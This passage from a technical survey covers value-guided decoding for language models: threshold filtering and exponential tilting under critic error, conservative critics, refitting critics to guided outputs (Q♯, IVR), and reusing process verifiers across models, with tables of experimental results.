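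Huang and colleagues suggest that the gains were small because outputs were graded only as right or wrong. With such grading, the ideal policy raises the probability of every correct output by the same factor. The largest density ratio then equals the average one, so best-of-N with a well-chosen N is already close to optimal. They expect larger gains with finer grading, such as marking the steps of a proof as well as its final answer.

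The theorem covers a single choice among complete outputs. It doesn't extend to a critic that steers hundreds of successive tokens, and Rohatgi and colleagues' impossibility result rules out a comparable guarantee for such a critic.

### Rejecting tokens below a threshold

Value-filtered decoding, which Einbinder and colleagues introduced in May 2026, instead restricts which tokens can be chosen at each step. It allows a token only if the predicted chance of a safe output after that token is at least c, and it keeps the base policy's relative probabilities among the allowed tokens. Of all next-token policies that never choose a token below this threshold, it has the smallest KL divergence from the base policy.

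The system draws a token from the base policy and keeps it if it passes. Otherwise it draws up to 39 more and takes the first that passes. If none does, it takes the one with the highest score.

An exact critic would also limit how often the filter changes an output that would have been safe anyway. Suppose the base policy is safe with probability p on a given prompt. Of the outputs whose value ever drops below c, at most a fraction c end safely, so the safe ones number at most c/(1 − c) times the unsafe ones. Unsafe outputs make up 1 − p of the total. The share of safe outputs that the filter would alter is therefore at most

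[c/(1 − c)] × [(1 − p)/p].

This is 11% for p = 0.9 and c = 0.5, and it doesn't grow with output length. At p = 0.5 with the same c, it is 100%, which is uninformative.

This argument fails for a learned critic, so Einbinder and colleagues calibrate the threshold c. They take held-out safe outputs from the base policy, record the lowest score along each one, and set c so that only a chosen share of these scores, such as 5%, fall below it. This works however inaccurate the critic is, because it concerns only outputs the base policy generates on its own. For the same reason, it gives no guarantee about the safety of outputs once the filter has intervened.

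### Filtering and tilting under critic error

If no score is wrong by more than δ, the filter's probabilities stay exactly right unless some token's true value is within δ of the threshold. For exponential tilting, Einbinder and colleagues prove that score errors of this size can move up to tanh(δ/(2η)) of the probability. With δ = 0.05, the maximum is 24% at η = 0.1 and 85% at η = 0.02.

The filter loses this advantage when many values lie near the threshold. If two tokens have true values of 0.49 and 0.51 and c is 0.50, errors of just over 0.01 can make it select the wrong one every time. This mistake lowers safety by only two percentage points, so the amount of probability moved is an imperfect measure of harm.

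A second result compares the true values of the chosen tokens, under narrower assumptions:

- The base policy's average next-token value is below c, in truth and according to the critic.
- At each prefix, the tilt is just strong enough to bring the average predicted value up to c.
- Every error has size δ and moves the score towards the threshold, from above or below.

Let M be the probability that the filter picks a token whose true value is below c, and P the probability that the tilt picks one whose true value is above c. The filter's average true value then exceeds the tilt's by at least 2δ(1 − M − P), which is positive when M + P is less than 1.

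This is weaker evidence of robustness than it may seem, because the filter is the stricter rule. It requires every admitted token to reach c, while the tilt requires only the average to do so. In one of the paper's simulations, 50 equally likely tokens have values spread evenly from 0 to 1, and c is 0.65. Without errors, the filter's average is 0.83 and the tilt's is 0.65, a gap of 0.18. Errors of 0.20 in the assumed form reduce the filter's lead to 0.11.

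Einbinder and colleagues also tested the two rules on prompts from three safety datasets, adding random noise of up to twice the critic scores' usual standard deviation within an output. The critic was a small network that took the language model's internal state as input. The table shows the percentage of outputs that an AI judge marked harmless, with standard errors of about two percentage points for the steered outputs.

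| Prompts | Unsteered | Filter, no noise | Filter, most noise | Tilt, no noise | Tilt, most noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 84 | 93.5 | 94.5 | 90.5 | 89.0 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 76 | 93.5 | 87.5 | 79.5 | 79.5 |
| BeaverTails | 86 | 92.5 | 89.5 | 88.5 | 87.0 |

The filter did better in 14 of 15 comparisons, counting intermediate noise levels. But it was already ahead without noise, and noise didn't hurt it less than it hurt the tilt. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the filter's rate fell by six points with noise, while the tilt's didn't change. The tilt also ran at the weakest of the five strengths used elsewhere in the paper, equivalent to η = 5, where it amplifies errors very little. The test therefore supports the filter as a safety method at these settings but doesn't show that it tolerates critic error better than a tilt of similar strength.

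The same judge labelled the critic's training data and the test outputs, so any systematic mistakes would favour all the steered systems. In a sample of 280 outputs, the researchers agreed with the judge 91.4% of the time.

The filter's clearest advantage was in preserving the base model's behaviour. At similar levels of safety, filtered outputs stayed closer in meaning to the unsteered ones than the other methods' outputs did. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the filter had no advantage in the trade-off between safety and helpfulness.

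A fixed threshold suits tasks where the base policy usually succeeds, as it did here. If a model solves a maths problem 5% of the time, there may be no next token that raises its chance of success to 50%, and a filter with that threshold would fall back on the highest-scoring candidate at nearly every step.

### The price of caution

Steering that is too cautious has little or no effect on the base policy's outputs. When Einbinder and colleagues allowed the filter to alter at most 5% of safe outputs, 83% of the filtered outputs on HH-RLHF were harmless, compared with 84% for the unsteered model. Raising the limit to 45% increased the harmless share to 93.5%. In Huang and colleagues' method, a very large β makes all the weights equal, so the result is an ordinary base-policy sample.

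CQL behaves differently with tilting. As α grows, the penalty drives the scores towards the logarithm of the base probabilities plus a constant. A policy proportional to exp(Q), as in CQL's theory, then matches the data policy. But tilting multiplies by the base probabilities again. At η = 0.1, this raises each of them to the 11th power, so the steered policy in the three-token example picks A 99% of the time. Success falls to 50%, below the unsteered 53.6%. An overly conservative critic can therefore make steered text more predictable and worse.

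The right amount of caution varies with the data. In Kang and colleagues' tests, methods that constrained the policy transferred better between benchmarks than methods that lowered the critic's values. The latter generally did worse on data from an agent's whole course of learning. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Prudencio, Maximo and Colombini, 2022) lists adjusting the degree of conservatism dynamically as an open problem. Developers working with text can generate guided outputs and measure the reward at several settings, which is often too expensive or dangerous with a robot.

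Lowering scores also can't help when the critic underrates a good option. In the hidden-code example, a penalty on rare sequences would make the code even harder to find.

Conservative methods do not correct a wrong target either. In the left-or-right example, the base policy takes both turns equally often, so CQL's penalty is nearly the same for each and the left turn keeps the higher estimated value. A filter with a threshold of 0.08 rejects the right turn, whose exact Q is 0.05. This removes the only path to a reward of 1, and every output earns 0.1. A threshold of 0.04 admits both turns and then rejects the failing route after a right turn, which raises the mean reward to 0.55.

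## Refitting the critic to guided outputs

Penalties and filters limit the harm from the critic's inaccurate scores, but they add no information about the text that steering produces. A developer can get that information by sampling guided outputs, scoring them and fitting the critic again. The new critic's estimates depend on which policy begins each training output and which policy finishes it.

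| Beginning | Ending | Prefixes in the data | What the labels average to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Base | Base | Base-model value |
| Guided | Base | Guided | Base-model value |
| Guided | Guided | Guided | Guided policy's mean reward |
| Base | Guided | Base | Guided policy's mean reward |

In Q♯, Zhou and colleagues refit the critic on outputs that the guided policy begins and the base policy finishes. Iterative Value Refinement (IVR), the method in *Evolutionary Guided Decoding*, uses outputs that the guided policy generates from start to finish.

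### From DAgger to Q♯

Q♯ collects data the way DAgger does, the remedy for compounding mistakes in imitation learning. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows that a learner that errs with probability ε in the situations an expert encounters can make up to T²ε mistakes over T steps. For ε = 0.001 and T = 100, that is up to 10 mistakes, compared with 0.1 if errors didn't compound.

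In DAgger (dataset aggregation), the learner retrains after each round on all the expert's labels so far. The extra loss then grows only in proportion to T, if the expert could recover from the learner's mistakes within a few steps. This guarantee requires a number of rounds roughly proportional to T.

DAgger counts every disagreement with the expert equally. Ross and Bagnell (2014), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, point out that a learner could therefore learn to drive off a cliff, because the expert's actions are easy to imitate during the fall. In their method, AggreVaTe, the learner acts until a random moment, tries some action and hands control to the expert. The cost from then on becomes the label for that action.

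Q♯ puts the base policy in the expert's place. Each round works as follows:

1. Pick a random position in the output.
2. Let the guided policy write up to that position and the base policy write the rest.
3. Label every prefix after the switch with the final reward.
4. Add these examples to those from earlier rounds and refit the critic.

Prefixes before the switch get no label, because the guided policy generated part of the text that followed them. Every label comes from a completion generated by the base policy, so the regression still estimates the base policy's reward distribution, from which the soft value can be computed.

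Starting rollouts with guided text helps most where steering leads to text that the base policy seldom writes. In the hidden-code example, about half of these rollouts would begin with the 20 zeros, compared with one in a million unguided outputs. Seeing the code once would still take about two million rollouts, because the critic does not steer towards it.

In imitation learning, it would matter that a base policy is not an expert. Chang, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2015), in *Learning to Search Better than Your Teacher*, compare ways to pair beginnings and endings from the reference and learned policies. If the reference policy generates the beginnings, the learner never sees the states that follow its own mistakes. If a mediocre reference policy generates all the endings, the learner can end up with a policy that could be greatly improved by changing one decision. Their counterexample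 works like the left-or-right example. They recommend using the learned policy to generate the beginnings, and using the reference policy for some endings and the learned policy for others.

Exact soft values avoid the problem with reference endings because they account for the best possible steering of later tokens. A version of Q♯ that steered with mean rewards would still have that problem.

The same allowance can make soft values too optimistic. Ross and Bagnell describe an expert who can drive quickly along a narrow road between cliffs, which no policy available to the learner can do. The expert's results favour the narrow road, so the learner takes it and eventually falls off. In the left-or-right example at η = 0.1, suppose the critic has the correct soft value for each turn but gives the same value to both routes after the right turn. The guided policy then turns right more than 99%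 of the time and succeeds on only 5% of those attempts, so the mean reward falls from 0.075 without steering to 0.05. Guided endings would reveal the mistake, because the right turn earns an average of only 0.05 in them, whereas base-policy endings would leave its soft value at 0.70.

The version of Q♯ that Zhou and colleagues analyse also picks a uniformly random token at the switch, so that the critic's training data covers every option. Their error bound grows in proportion to the number of possible tokens, and a random token from a large vocabulary would usually be nonsense. The practical version samples the token from the base policy instead, so it collects few examples of tokens that the base policy rarely produces.

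Each rollout also yields only one example with a fully guided prefix followed by a candidate token, which is what the critic has to score during steering. A rollout for a 500-token output yields about 250 labelled examples on average, but all but the first include base-policy text, in growing amounts.

### What IVR converges to

IVR samples four outputs per prompt from the current guided policy, labels every prefix with its output's final reward, and fits the critic by squared error. Its equation for the next policy tilts the original base policy by the new scores, but its pseudocode replaces the base policy with the guided one before the next round, which produces a different policy.

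In the pseudocode, scores from successive critics add up in the exponent. Each round tilts the current policy by its own Q, so if the critics are exact, the mean reward can't fall from one round to the next. But the steering gets stronger every round, nothing limits how far the policy moves from the original model, and the sampler has to run every earlier critic at each token.

Under the equation, the policy after round k + 1 is

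π_(k+1)(a|s) ∝ π0(a|s) exp(Q_k(s,a)/η),

where Q_k is the mean reward when π_k writes the rest. With exact critics this process settles from the end of the output backwards. At the last token Q is simply the reward, so the rule there is final after one round. The rule for the token before it depends only on the last one, so it is final after two. An output of H tokens therefore settles within H rounds, on the one policy that equals the base policy tilted by its own Q.

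That argument requires that outputs end and prefixes never recur. In *An Alternative Softmax Operator for Reinforcement Learning*, Asadi and Littman (2016) give an example with two states, one of which can lead back to itself, where the same kind of update has two fixed points. A learning algorithm using sampled data moved back and forth between them. To guarantee a single fixed point, Asadi and Littman replace the mean under the tilted policy with the logarithm of an exponential average, which is the soft value for a base policy that chooses every action equally often.

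IVR's limit can't earn less than the base policy. To see why, swap the two policies in the performance difference lemma:

J(π0) − J(π) = E_π0[sum over t of sum over a of (π0(a|s_t) − π(a|s_t)) Q^π(s_t,a)].

Here Q^π is the limiting policy's own Q. Since π tilts π0 towards high values of Q^π, the inner sum is never positive.

Even so, the limit need not be the best trade-off between reward and KL divergence. A soft value is the mean reward under the optimal policy minus η times the KL divergence that policy accumulates over the rest of the output. IVR's labels include the reward but not the KL term, so a prefix that needs heavy steering to succeed can score as high as one that needs little.

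Suppose the base policy chooses equally often between two first tokens. It then succeeds 50% of the time after the easy token and 1% of the time after the hard one. At η = 0.1, exact critics give these results:

| Score used for steering | Chooses the easy token | Succeeds | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy's mean reward (round 1) | 99.3% | 99.99% | 1.37 |
| Guided policy's mean reward (round 2 onwards) | 51.1% | 99.8% | 2.58 |
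| Soft value | 98.0% | 99.99% | 1.37 |

After the first round, steering makes success almost certain from either token, so the refitted critic scores them almost equally, at 0.99995 and 0.996. The guided policy then takes the hard token almost half the time. Refitting nearly doubles the KL divergence and slightly lowers the success rate. The earlier guarantee doesn't rule this out because it covers tilting a policy by its own Q, and here the guided policy's Q tilts the base policy.

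In the left-or-right example, the same kind of refitting helped greatly because it corrected the right turn's low score. Refitting to mean guided reward stops the critic from underrating steps after which the base policy would choose badly, but it also ignores how far guidance must depart from the base policy to correct those later choices.

### Charging for later steering

A developer can restore the missing cost by changing the label. For a prefix in a guided output, the corrected label is

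R − η × sum over later tokens of log(π1(a|s)/π0(a|s)),

where π1 is the policy that wrote the output. The sampler already computes both probabilities, so the correction requires no extra rollouts.

In the two-token example, a guided output that succeeds after the hard token has a corrected label of 1 − 0.1 log(0.9955/0.01), or 0.54. One that fails has a label of 0 − 0.1 log(0.0045/0.99), which is also 0.54. The formula for the optimal policy implies that once the later steering is optimal, every ending of a prefix has the same corrected label, equal to the prefix's soft value. Estimating that value from base-policy endings would depend on successes that occur once in 100 attempts, so guided endings could be a much less noisy source of soft values when success is rare.

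*A KL-regularization Framework for Learning to Plan with Adaptive Priors* (2025) proves that repeated evaluation and improvement reach the regularised optimum if both steps include the KL penalty and the number of actions is finite. Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, penalise later KL divergence in a similar way when fine-tuning a language model. Their method matched PPO on the regularised objective in summarisation and dialogue, and an AI judge preferred its outputs. Those experiments update the model's weights, so they show that such a critic can be trained but don't test whether it can steer a frozen model.

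### Branches that guided sampling stops visiting

The analysis so far assumes that the new critic is exact at every prefix, including those the guided policy never reaches. A critic fitted to samples from the guided policy has no training data at those prefixes, so its estimates there may be inaccurate.

In the left-or-right example with η = 0.01, the first guided policy turns right 0.7% of the time, so four guided outputs for one prompt will all go left with probability 97%. A second critic fitted only to those outputs would learn nothing about the right turn and could keep scoring it near 0.05, even though steering would now succeed there. The second guided policy would then avoid the right turn for the same reason as the first. At η = 0.1, the first guided policy turns right 38% of the time, and the probability that all four outputs go left falls to 15%.

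A critic that generalises across prompts might escape this problem. Among 1,000 similar prompts, about 27 of the 4,000 guided outputs would take the good branch at η = 0.01, and nearly all of those would succeed. But if reaching the good branch required three such choices in a row, only about one output in three million would reach it.

Gentler steering during data collection reduces this risk. *Evolutionary Guided Decoding* collected its second-round data at one fixed strength, equivalent to η = 0.5 in units of its reward models, and varied the strength only at test time. Keeping earlier data also helps. Q♯ keeps the first round's unguided outputs in its training set, whereas IVR's pseudocode fits each round to new outputs alone. Ross and Bagnell recommend training on data from earlier policies for another reason, to stop successive policies from oscillating.

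Ross and Bagnell also analyse the arrangement in the last row of the opening table, which they call NRPI (no-regret policy iteration). A fixed policy generates the start of each output and the current learner completes it. In the left-or-right example, half the rollouts would go right and almost all of those would earn 1, so the new critic would immediately learn that the neglected branch has high value. But the critic is trained on few of the prefixes that strong steering produces, and the guarantee weakens as the best policy's states differ more from those in the training data.

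### What a second round added

Zhou and colleagues tested their design choices by steering 8-billion-parameter Llama models on validation problems, which they had held out from the training sets.

| Critic's training data | GSM8K, Llama 3 | MATH, Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| One round, one prefix from each output | 80.5% | 64.5% |
| One round, all labelled prefixes | 82.3% | 67.4% |
| Two rounds, all labelled prefixes | 83.5% | 68.5% |

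The second round added 1.2 points on GSM8K and 1.1 on MATH, and further rounds brought no major improvement. Each validation set held about 750 problems, so each accuracy has a standard error of roughly 1.5 points. Accuracy rose on both tasks, but neither gain is clearly distinguishable from noise.

The experiment also doesn't show that guided prefixes caused the second round's gains. The first round used 16 unguided outputs per problem. The second repeated the collection with guided prefixes, added the results to the old data and retrained the critic from scratch, so the second critic trained on about twice as many outputs. The first two rows of the table suggest that the amount of data matters. Using more prefixes from the same kind of unguided output raised accuracy by 1.8 and 2.9 points, more than the second round did. A fair control would give the critic another 16 unguided outputs per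 problem.

IVR's main results cover summarisation (up to 64 output tokens) and dialogue (up to 128). On summarisation, IVR reached a reward of about 3.5 at a token-level KL divergence of 0.8, while the other methods stayed below 3.2 and began to decline beyond a divergence of 0.4. On dialogue, at a divergence of 0.3, IVR reached 1.75, compared with about 1.5 for Value Augmented Sampling and 1.3 for a FUDGE-style critic. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fine-tunes the model on comparisons between outputs, levelled off at 1.65.

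These curves show that two-round IVR worked well at the strengths tested. They compare it with other systems, so they don't isolate the effect of refitting. They also can't show how much IVR loses by leaving out the KL penalty, because none of the competing critics predicted soft values.

The comparison with a one-round version used blockwise beam search. The table gives average rewards.

| Critic | Summarisation | Dialogue |
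|---|---|---|
| FUDGE-style | 4.05 | about 2.7 |
| Value Augmented Sampling | 4.15 | about 2.7 |
| IVR, one round | 4.25 | 2.8 |
| IVR, two rounds | 4.3 | 3.1 |

On summarisation, the first round supplied 1.05 of the total gain of 1.1 over the unsteered model's score of 3.2. The second round clearly mattered more on dialogue. In a separate dialogue run, a third round raised the reward only to 3.15, and *Evolutionary Guided Decoding* takes this as a sign that two rounds are enough.

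Beam search ignores the KL penalty, so its omission from IVR's labels does no harm in this test. Beam search also differs from the guided sampling that produced the second round's data. The critic therefore predicts the results of a policy that differs from both the one that generated the unguided outputs and the one that completes outputs during the search. It still helps, which suggests that some of what it learned carries over from one steering method to another.

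The second round's gain could also come from extra samples, since that round draws another four outputs per prompt. Without refitting, raising the number of outputs per prompt to four noticeably improved the dialogue results, while a fifth added little. Sample count alone is therefore less likely to explain the gain on dialogue, but the second round adds four outputs, not just one. *ReGuide* (2026), which trains robot policies on their own guided rollouts, includes the missing control by comparing equal numbers of added guided and unguided rollouts. The guided ones did better by 7 to 10 points on two tasks and about 7 on a third. This shows that guided data can be worth more per sample when retraining a policy, but not that a text critic benefits equally.

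The reward model that labelled IVR's training data also scored its summaries and dialogues at test time. If that model overrates some style of answer, guided sampling will produce more such answers, the next critic will learn to favour them, and the measured reward will rise even if quality doesn't. As a partial check, GPT-4 compared the dialogue outputs with the unsteered model's and preferred IVR's 77.5% of the time, against 68.5% for Value Augmented Sampling and 72.5% for DPO. So IVR's reward gains over those methods probably reflect some real improvement. The GPT-4 comparison doesn't include one-round IVR, though, so the evidence that refitting helped IVR comes only from the training reward model. The Q♯ results don't have this problem, because Zhou and colleagues checked answers against the correct ones.

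### Testing a critic on guided prefixes

Both papers judge a refitted critic by the quality of the steered outputs, which depends on the critic's target, the steering strength and the amount of data as well as the critic's accuracy. The direct test described earlier measures only accuracy, by completing guided and unguided prefixes and comparing the outcomes with the critic's scores.

The test is fair only if the policy that the critic describes completes the prefixes. A critic trained as in Q♯ describes the base policy, so the base policy should finish them. If the guided policy finished them instead, an exact critic would look badly wrong, because it scores the right turn at 0.05 while continued steering succeeds there almost every time. IVR's second critic describes π1, the policy that wrote its training outputs, but steers a new policy, π2. So π2 should write the prefixes and π1 should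 finish them, which requires keeping the first critic.

One completion per prefix is enough to detect a general bias. With 1,000 guided prefixes and 0/1 rewards, the average outcome has a standard error of at most 1.6 percentage points, so an average overestimate of five points would be easy to detect. Grouping prefixes by score shows where the critic is biased. For example, prefixes scored around 0.8 might succeed only 60% of the time. Measuring the critic's squared error requires several completions per prefix and a correction for sampling noise. With 32 completions and a true success rate of 50%, this noise adds 0.0078 to the squared error, about three times the 0.0025 from a critic that is typically wrong by 0.05. The developer can estimate the noise from the spread of each prefix's outcomes and subtract it.

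Repeating the test at several values of η shows how strongly one can steer before the scores become unreliable. The prefixes should come from the same prompts and positions each time. If the outcomes of guided and unguided prefixes with the same score fall equally short of that score, the critic overrates high-scoring prefixes in general, and more guided data may not be the best remedy.

Steering depends on the differences in value between candidate tokens, and a critic can get these wrong even when it is accurate on average. To test them, the developer can append several candidates to the same guided prefix, finish each with the same policy, and compare the results. *What Makes a Good Move?* (2026) describes comparing actions this way, with a common base policy continuing each one, as Monte Carlo policy improvement. The test takes a lot of compute, as Yang and colleagues' study of single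 tokens showed, so it suits a sample of prefixes where the critic changes the choice of token most.

For Q♯, the simpler test takes almost no extra work. Its second round already collects outputs that begin under guidance and finish under the base policy, so a developer can compare the first critic's scores with those outcomes before refitting. If they match at the intended steering strength, refitting has little shift error to remove.

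## Using a critic with a different model

A critic trained on one model's completions still predicts that model's results when a developer uses it to steer another. Developers often reuse critics this way because training one for every model is expensive and several process verifiers are publicly available. Both errors can then arise before steering begins. The critic may predict the wrong model's chance of success, and the second model may write prefixes unlike those in the critic's training data.

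### Labels depend on who finishes the solution

Researchers label a partial solution automatically by sampling several completions from a model and recording the share that reach the right answer. If 12 of 16 completions succeed, the label is 0.75. A verifier trained on such labels predicts how often the labelling model would finish correctly from that point, but another model may do much better or worse.

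Suppose a model can start a counting problem in two ways. It can write down a generating function, which leads to a short solution if the model can handle the algebra, or it can start listing cases, which is slow but simple.

| First step | Strong model succeeds | Weak model succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Generating function | 90% | 10% |
| Listing cases | 80% | 40% |

If the weak model takes each step half the time, it succeeds 25% of the time unaided. Tilting this one choice at η = 0.1 with the weak model's own values raises its success rate to 38.6%. Tilting with the strong model's values lowers it to 18.1%, because the weak model then picks the generating function 2.7 times as often as the other step. This happens even though the strong model's critic has no fitting error. The earlier guarantee doesn't apply because it covers only scores that rise with the steered model's own Q, and the strong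 model's values rank the two steps in the opposite order.

If the strong model instead succeeded 60% of the time after the generating function and 90% after listing cases, its values would be 0.5 too high for both steps. This wouldn't affect tilting, but a filter with a threshold of 0.5 would still wrongly admit both steps, since the weak model usually fails after either.

*Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (Qiao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) splits a verifier's error into fitting error and the gap between the labelling model's success rate and the steered model's. That gap is the target error when the steered model finishes the prefix without further guidance.

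One study trained a verifier on InternVL3-8B, a model that reasons about images and text, and tested it on held-out data with the original labels. The verifier's errors centred on zero for familiar kinds of problem and were larger for a geometry dataset left out of training. When a weaker model, InternVL2.5-2B, completed each prefix 16 times, the verifier's scores tended to be too high, even on a familiar kind of problem. The overestimate was larger on MathVision, a less familiar test, where the weaker model also wrote the prefixes.

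Their remedy attaches several scoring heads to one network, weights each head by its estimated reliability, and then shifts weight towards the heads that give lower scores. On four image-reasoning tests, picking the best of 16 answers with this verifier averaged 56.5% accuracy, compared with 55.0% for a standard verifier. Leaving out the shift towards lower scores lowered accuracy by 0.6 to 1.1 points, about as much as results varied between training runs.

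These tests used answers from InternVL3-8B, so they don't show whether the remedy helps the 2-billion-parameter model whose success the verifier overestimated. The shift changes a score only where the heads disagree. If every head has correctly learned that the strong model succeeds 90% of the time after the generating function, any weighting of the heads gives 0.90, however often the weak model fails. Qiao and colleagues discuss two other methods from 2026, QR-PRM and OT-PRM, which adjust scores with a separate calibration set. The calibration set can reveal the gap if the steered model writes its completions.

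### Verifiers paired with other generators

In *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) paired public verifiers with generators from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. They compared best-of-N with two forms of beam search, mostly at budgets of 4, 16, 64 and 256. The table summarises the search results on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The baseline is majority voting, which takes the most common answer among independent outputs and needs no verifier.

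| Verifier | Models that wrote its training solutions | Search with Llama-3.1-8B | Search with Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd (7B) | Mistral-7B | Worse than majority voting | Poor |
| RLHFlow-Mistral (8B) | Mistral-7B | Worse than majority voting | Poor |
| RLHFlow-DeepSeek (8B) | DeepSeekMath-7B | Worse than majority voting | Poor |
| Skywork (7B) | Llama 2, Qwen2-Math | Improves with budget | Improves with budget |
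| Qwen2.5-Math (7B, 72B) | Qwen2-Math, Qwen2.5-Math | Improves with budget | Improves with budget |

Liu and colleagues attribute the poor results to verifiers that generalise badly to other models' solutions. But none of these verifiers was trained on Llama-3.1-8B's solutions, and some still guided it well, so mismatch can't fully explain the results. With a verifier and search method chosen to suit it, Llama-3.1-8B reached 80.6%, compared with 66.4% for majority voting and 49.8% for a single attempt.

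Verifier quality clearly matters too, since verifiers that were better at judging individual steps produced better search results. The Qwen2.5-Math verifiers' developers also used a language model as a judge to remove wrong steps that the automatic labels had marked as correct. Whether a step is correct doesn't depend on which model finishes the solution, so this filtering may have helped the verifiers transfer to other models as well as made them more accurate. The experiment doesn't include a verifier trained on Llama-3.1-8B's own completions, so it can't show how much the mismatch worsens the results.

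Best-of-N usually beat search with the Math-Shepherd and RLHFlow verifiers, while search did better with the other two families. This fits the earlier point that reranking has no target error, although the finished solutions may still differ from a borrowed verifier's training data. During search, the verifier also has to predict whether the generator can finish from each step.

The two RLHFlow verifiers come from the same Llama model but were trained on different solutions, so comparing them shows more directly how training data affects a verifier. The DeepSeekMath solutions averaged 333 tokens and the Mistral solutions 237. At the same budget, search with the DeepSeek-trained verifier produced nearly twice as many tokens as search with the Mistral-trained one.

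In one example, the task was to find the smallest positive multiple of 30 that uses only the digits 0 and 2. Search with the Mistral-trained verifier took 890 tokens and incorrectly answered 660, which contains the digit 6. Search with the DeepSeek-trained verifier took 2,419 tokens and correctly answered 2220. Each verifier gave the final answer from its search a score of 0.81.

A larger verifier helped even with a small generator. Qwen2.5-7B solved 76.8% of MATH-500 problems in a single attempt and 83.6% by majority voting. A 7-billion-parameter verifier raised accuracy to 88.0%, and a 72-billion-parameter one raised it to 91.0%.

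### When search falls behind plain sampling

Search can also fail when the verifier is trained on the generator's own solutions. In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yu, Li and Wang (2025) compared the coverage of beam search and independent sampling at equal numbers of finished outputs. Coverage is the share of problems with at least one correct output. Beam search used more compute, because it generated eight candidate steps for every path it kept.

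One of their verifiers was an outcome value model trained on 50 or 100 of the generator's own solutions per problem. The other was trained on the public Math-Shepherd step labels. The table shows how many points of coverage search gained or lost relative to sampling, with DeepSeekMath 7B as the generator. Level 5 problems are the hardest, and "unseen" means that neither the generator nor the verifier was trained on problems at that level.

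| Verifier | Outputs | Level 1 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Level 4, unseen | Level 5, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own solutions | 1 | +11.6 | +17.7 | +7.0 | +14.1 | +1.2 |
| Own solutions | 32 | −3.1 | −19.3 | −23.9 | −25.8 | −32.8 |
| Math-Shepherd labels | 1 | +8.5 | +13.5 | +2.5 | +8.1 | +5.0 |
| Math-Shepherd labels | 32 | −11.6 | −43.8 | −37.8 | −46.1 | −39.1 |

With both verifiers, search helped when it produced one output but hurt when it produced 32, so the reversal doesn't require a mismatch between models. The Math-Shepherd verifier did worse on these problems, but on GSM8K, search with it scored only about 5 points below sampling at 32 outputs, compared with about 10 for the outcome value model. Yu and colleagues found noise and missing labels in the Math-Shepherd data, so the gap between the two verifiers is a poor measure of mismatch.

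Sampling catches up because its attempts are independent. If a generator solves a problem 5% of the time, 32 independent outputs include a correct one with probability 81%. In a beam search, many outputs share their early steps, so if the verifier discards every opening that could lead to a correct solution, all 32 outputs fail.

Yu and colleagues traced failures of the outcome value model by completing each candidate path 4 times on GSM8K and 16 times on MATH. They called a path valid if any completion reached the right answer. In 77% to 89% of failed searches, the generator had produced a valid path and the value model had discarded it. This standard is lenient, since a path from which the generator succeeds only 2% of the time has a 28% chance of counting as valid with 16 completions. Some of the discarded paths were therefore unlikely to succeed, and a good value model would also rank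 them low.

Two changes made the verifier more likely to keep a valid path. Sampling higher-scoring paths more often, instead of always keeping the top ones, helped by 5.4 points on MATH and by 10 to 12 points on the unseen levels at a moderate temperature. Having the generator finish each candidate once, then scoring the finished solution, helped by 1.7 to 6.0 points. This should especially suit borrowed critics, because the steered model writes the completion. Yu and colleagues measured the effect on individual selections, not on final coverage.

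A loss of coverage matters most when a reliable checker can identify the correct output, as with formal proofs. A loss of coverage doesn't mean that a user who receives one answer chosen by the verifier would do better with plain sampling.

### Critics that transferred

*Evolutionary Guided Decoding* reports a more successful transfer. The critic was trained on outputs from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model using IVR, which refits the critic to guided outputs. It then steered Llama models of three sizes on an instruction-following task. The table shows the results with blockwise beam search.

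| Average reward | 1B model | 3B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without critic | −7.71 | 1.56 | 7.67 |
| With critic | 3.78 | 13.34 | 20.42 |
| Gain | 11.49 | 11.78 | 12.75 |

The critic clearly remained useful for the 1B and 8B models, but critics trained for those models might have produced larger gains, and the experiment doesn't include them. Transfer may also be easier in this experiment because all three models belong to the Llama family and because of the task. A clear, relevant opening probably leads to a better response from any of them, whereas a mathematical step helps only if the model can finish the argument.

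In a safety test, a critic trained on a different model scored higher than one trained on the model being steered. The researchers trained one critic on an ordinary Llama-3-8B chat model and another on a version with its safety training removed. They then used each critic to steer both models on 200 jailbreak prompts, which try to elicit harmful answers.

| Steered model | No critic | Critic from ordinary model | Critic from uncensored model |
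|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.9% safe | 96.1% | 97.5% |
| Uncensored | 65.3% safe | 81.0% | 86.2% |

The researchers suggest that the uncensored model's more varied responses made better training data. This is plausible because the ordinary model answered only 7% of the prompts unsafely, which gave its critic few failures to learn from. But with 200 prompts, a safety rate near 96% has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so the ordinary model's results don't establish that the borrowed critic was better.

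### Measuring progress with a prover

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, use a second policy deliberately. They call it the prover, μ, and score a step by

Q(s,a) + α A_μ(s,a),

where Q belongs to the base policy, A_μ is the change in the prover's success rate across the step, and α sets the prover's weight.

The prover is meant to separate steps that the base policy's own success rate barely distinguishes. On a hard problem, a weak base policy fails after almost any step, so its Q is close to zero for good and bad steps alike. A very strong prover succeeds after almost any step, even one that merely restates the question, so its success rate hardly changes either. A useful prover succeeds after some of the base policy's steps and fails after others.

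One way to build such a prover is to give the base policy K attempts and count a success if any attempt is correct. The prover's success rate is then 1 − (1 − Q)^K. The table shows the resulting gap in success rate between two steps.

| Base policy's success rates | Gap with K = 1 | K = 4 | K = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% and 10% | 0.08 | 0.27 | 0.49 |
| 30% and 50% | 0.20 | 0.18 | Less than 0.001 |

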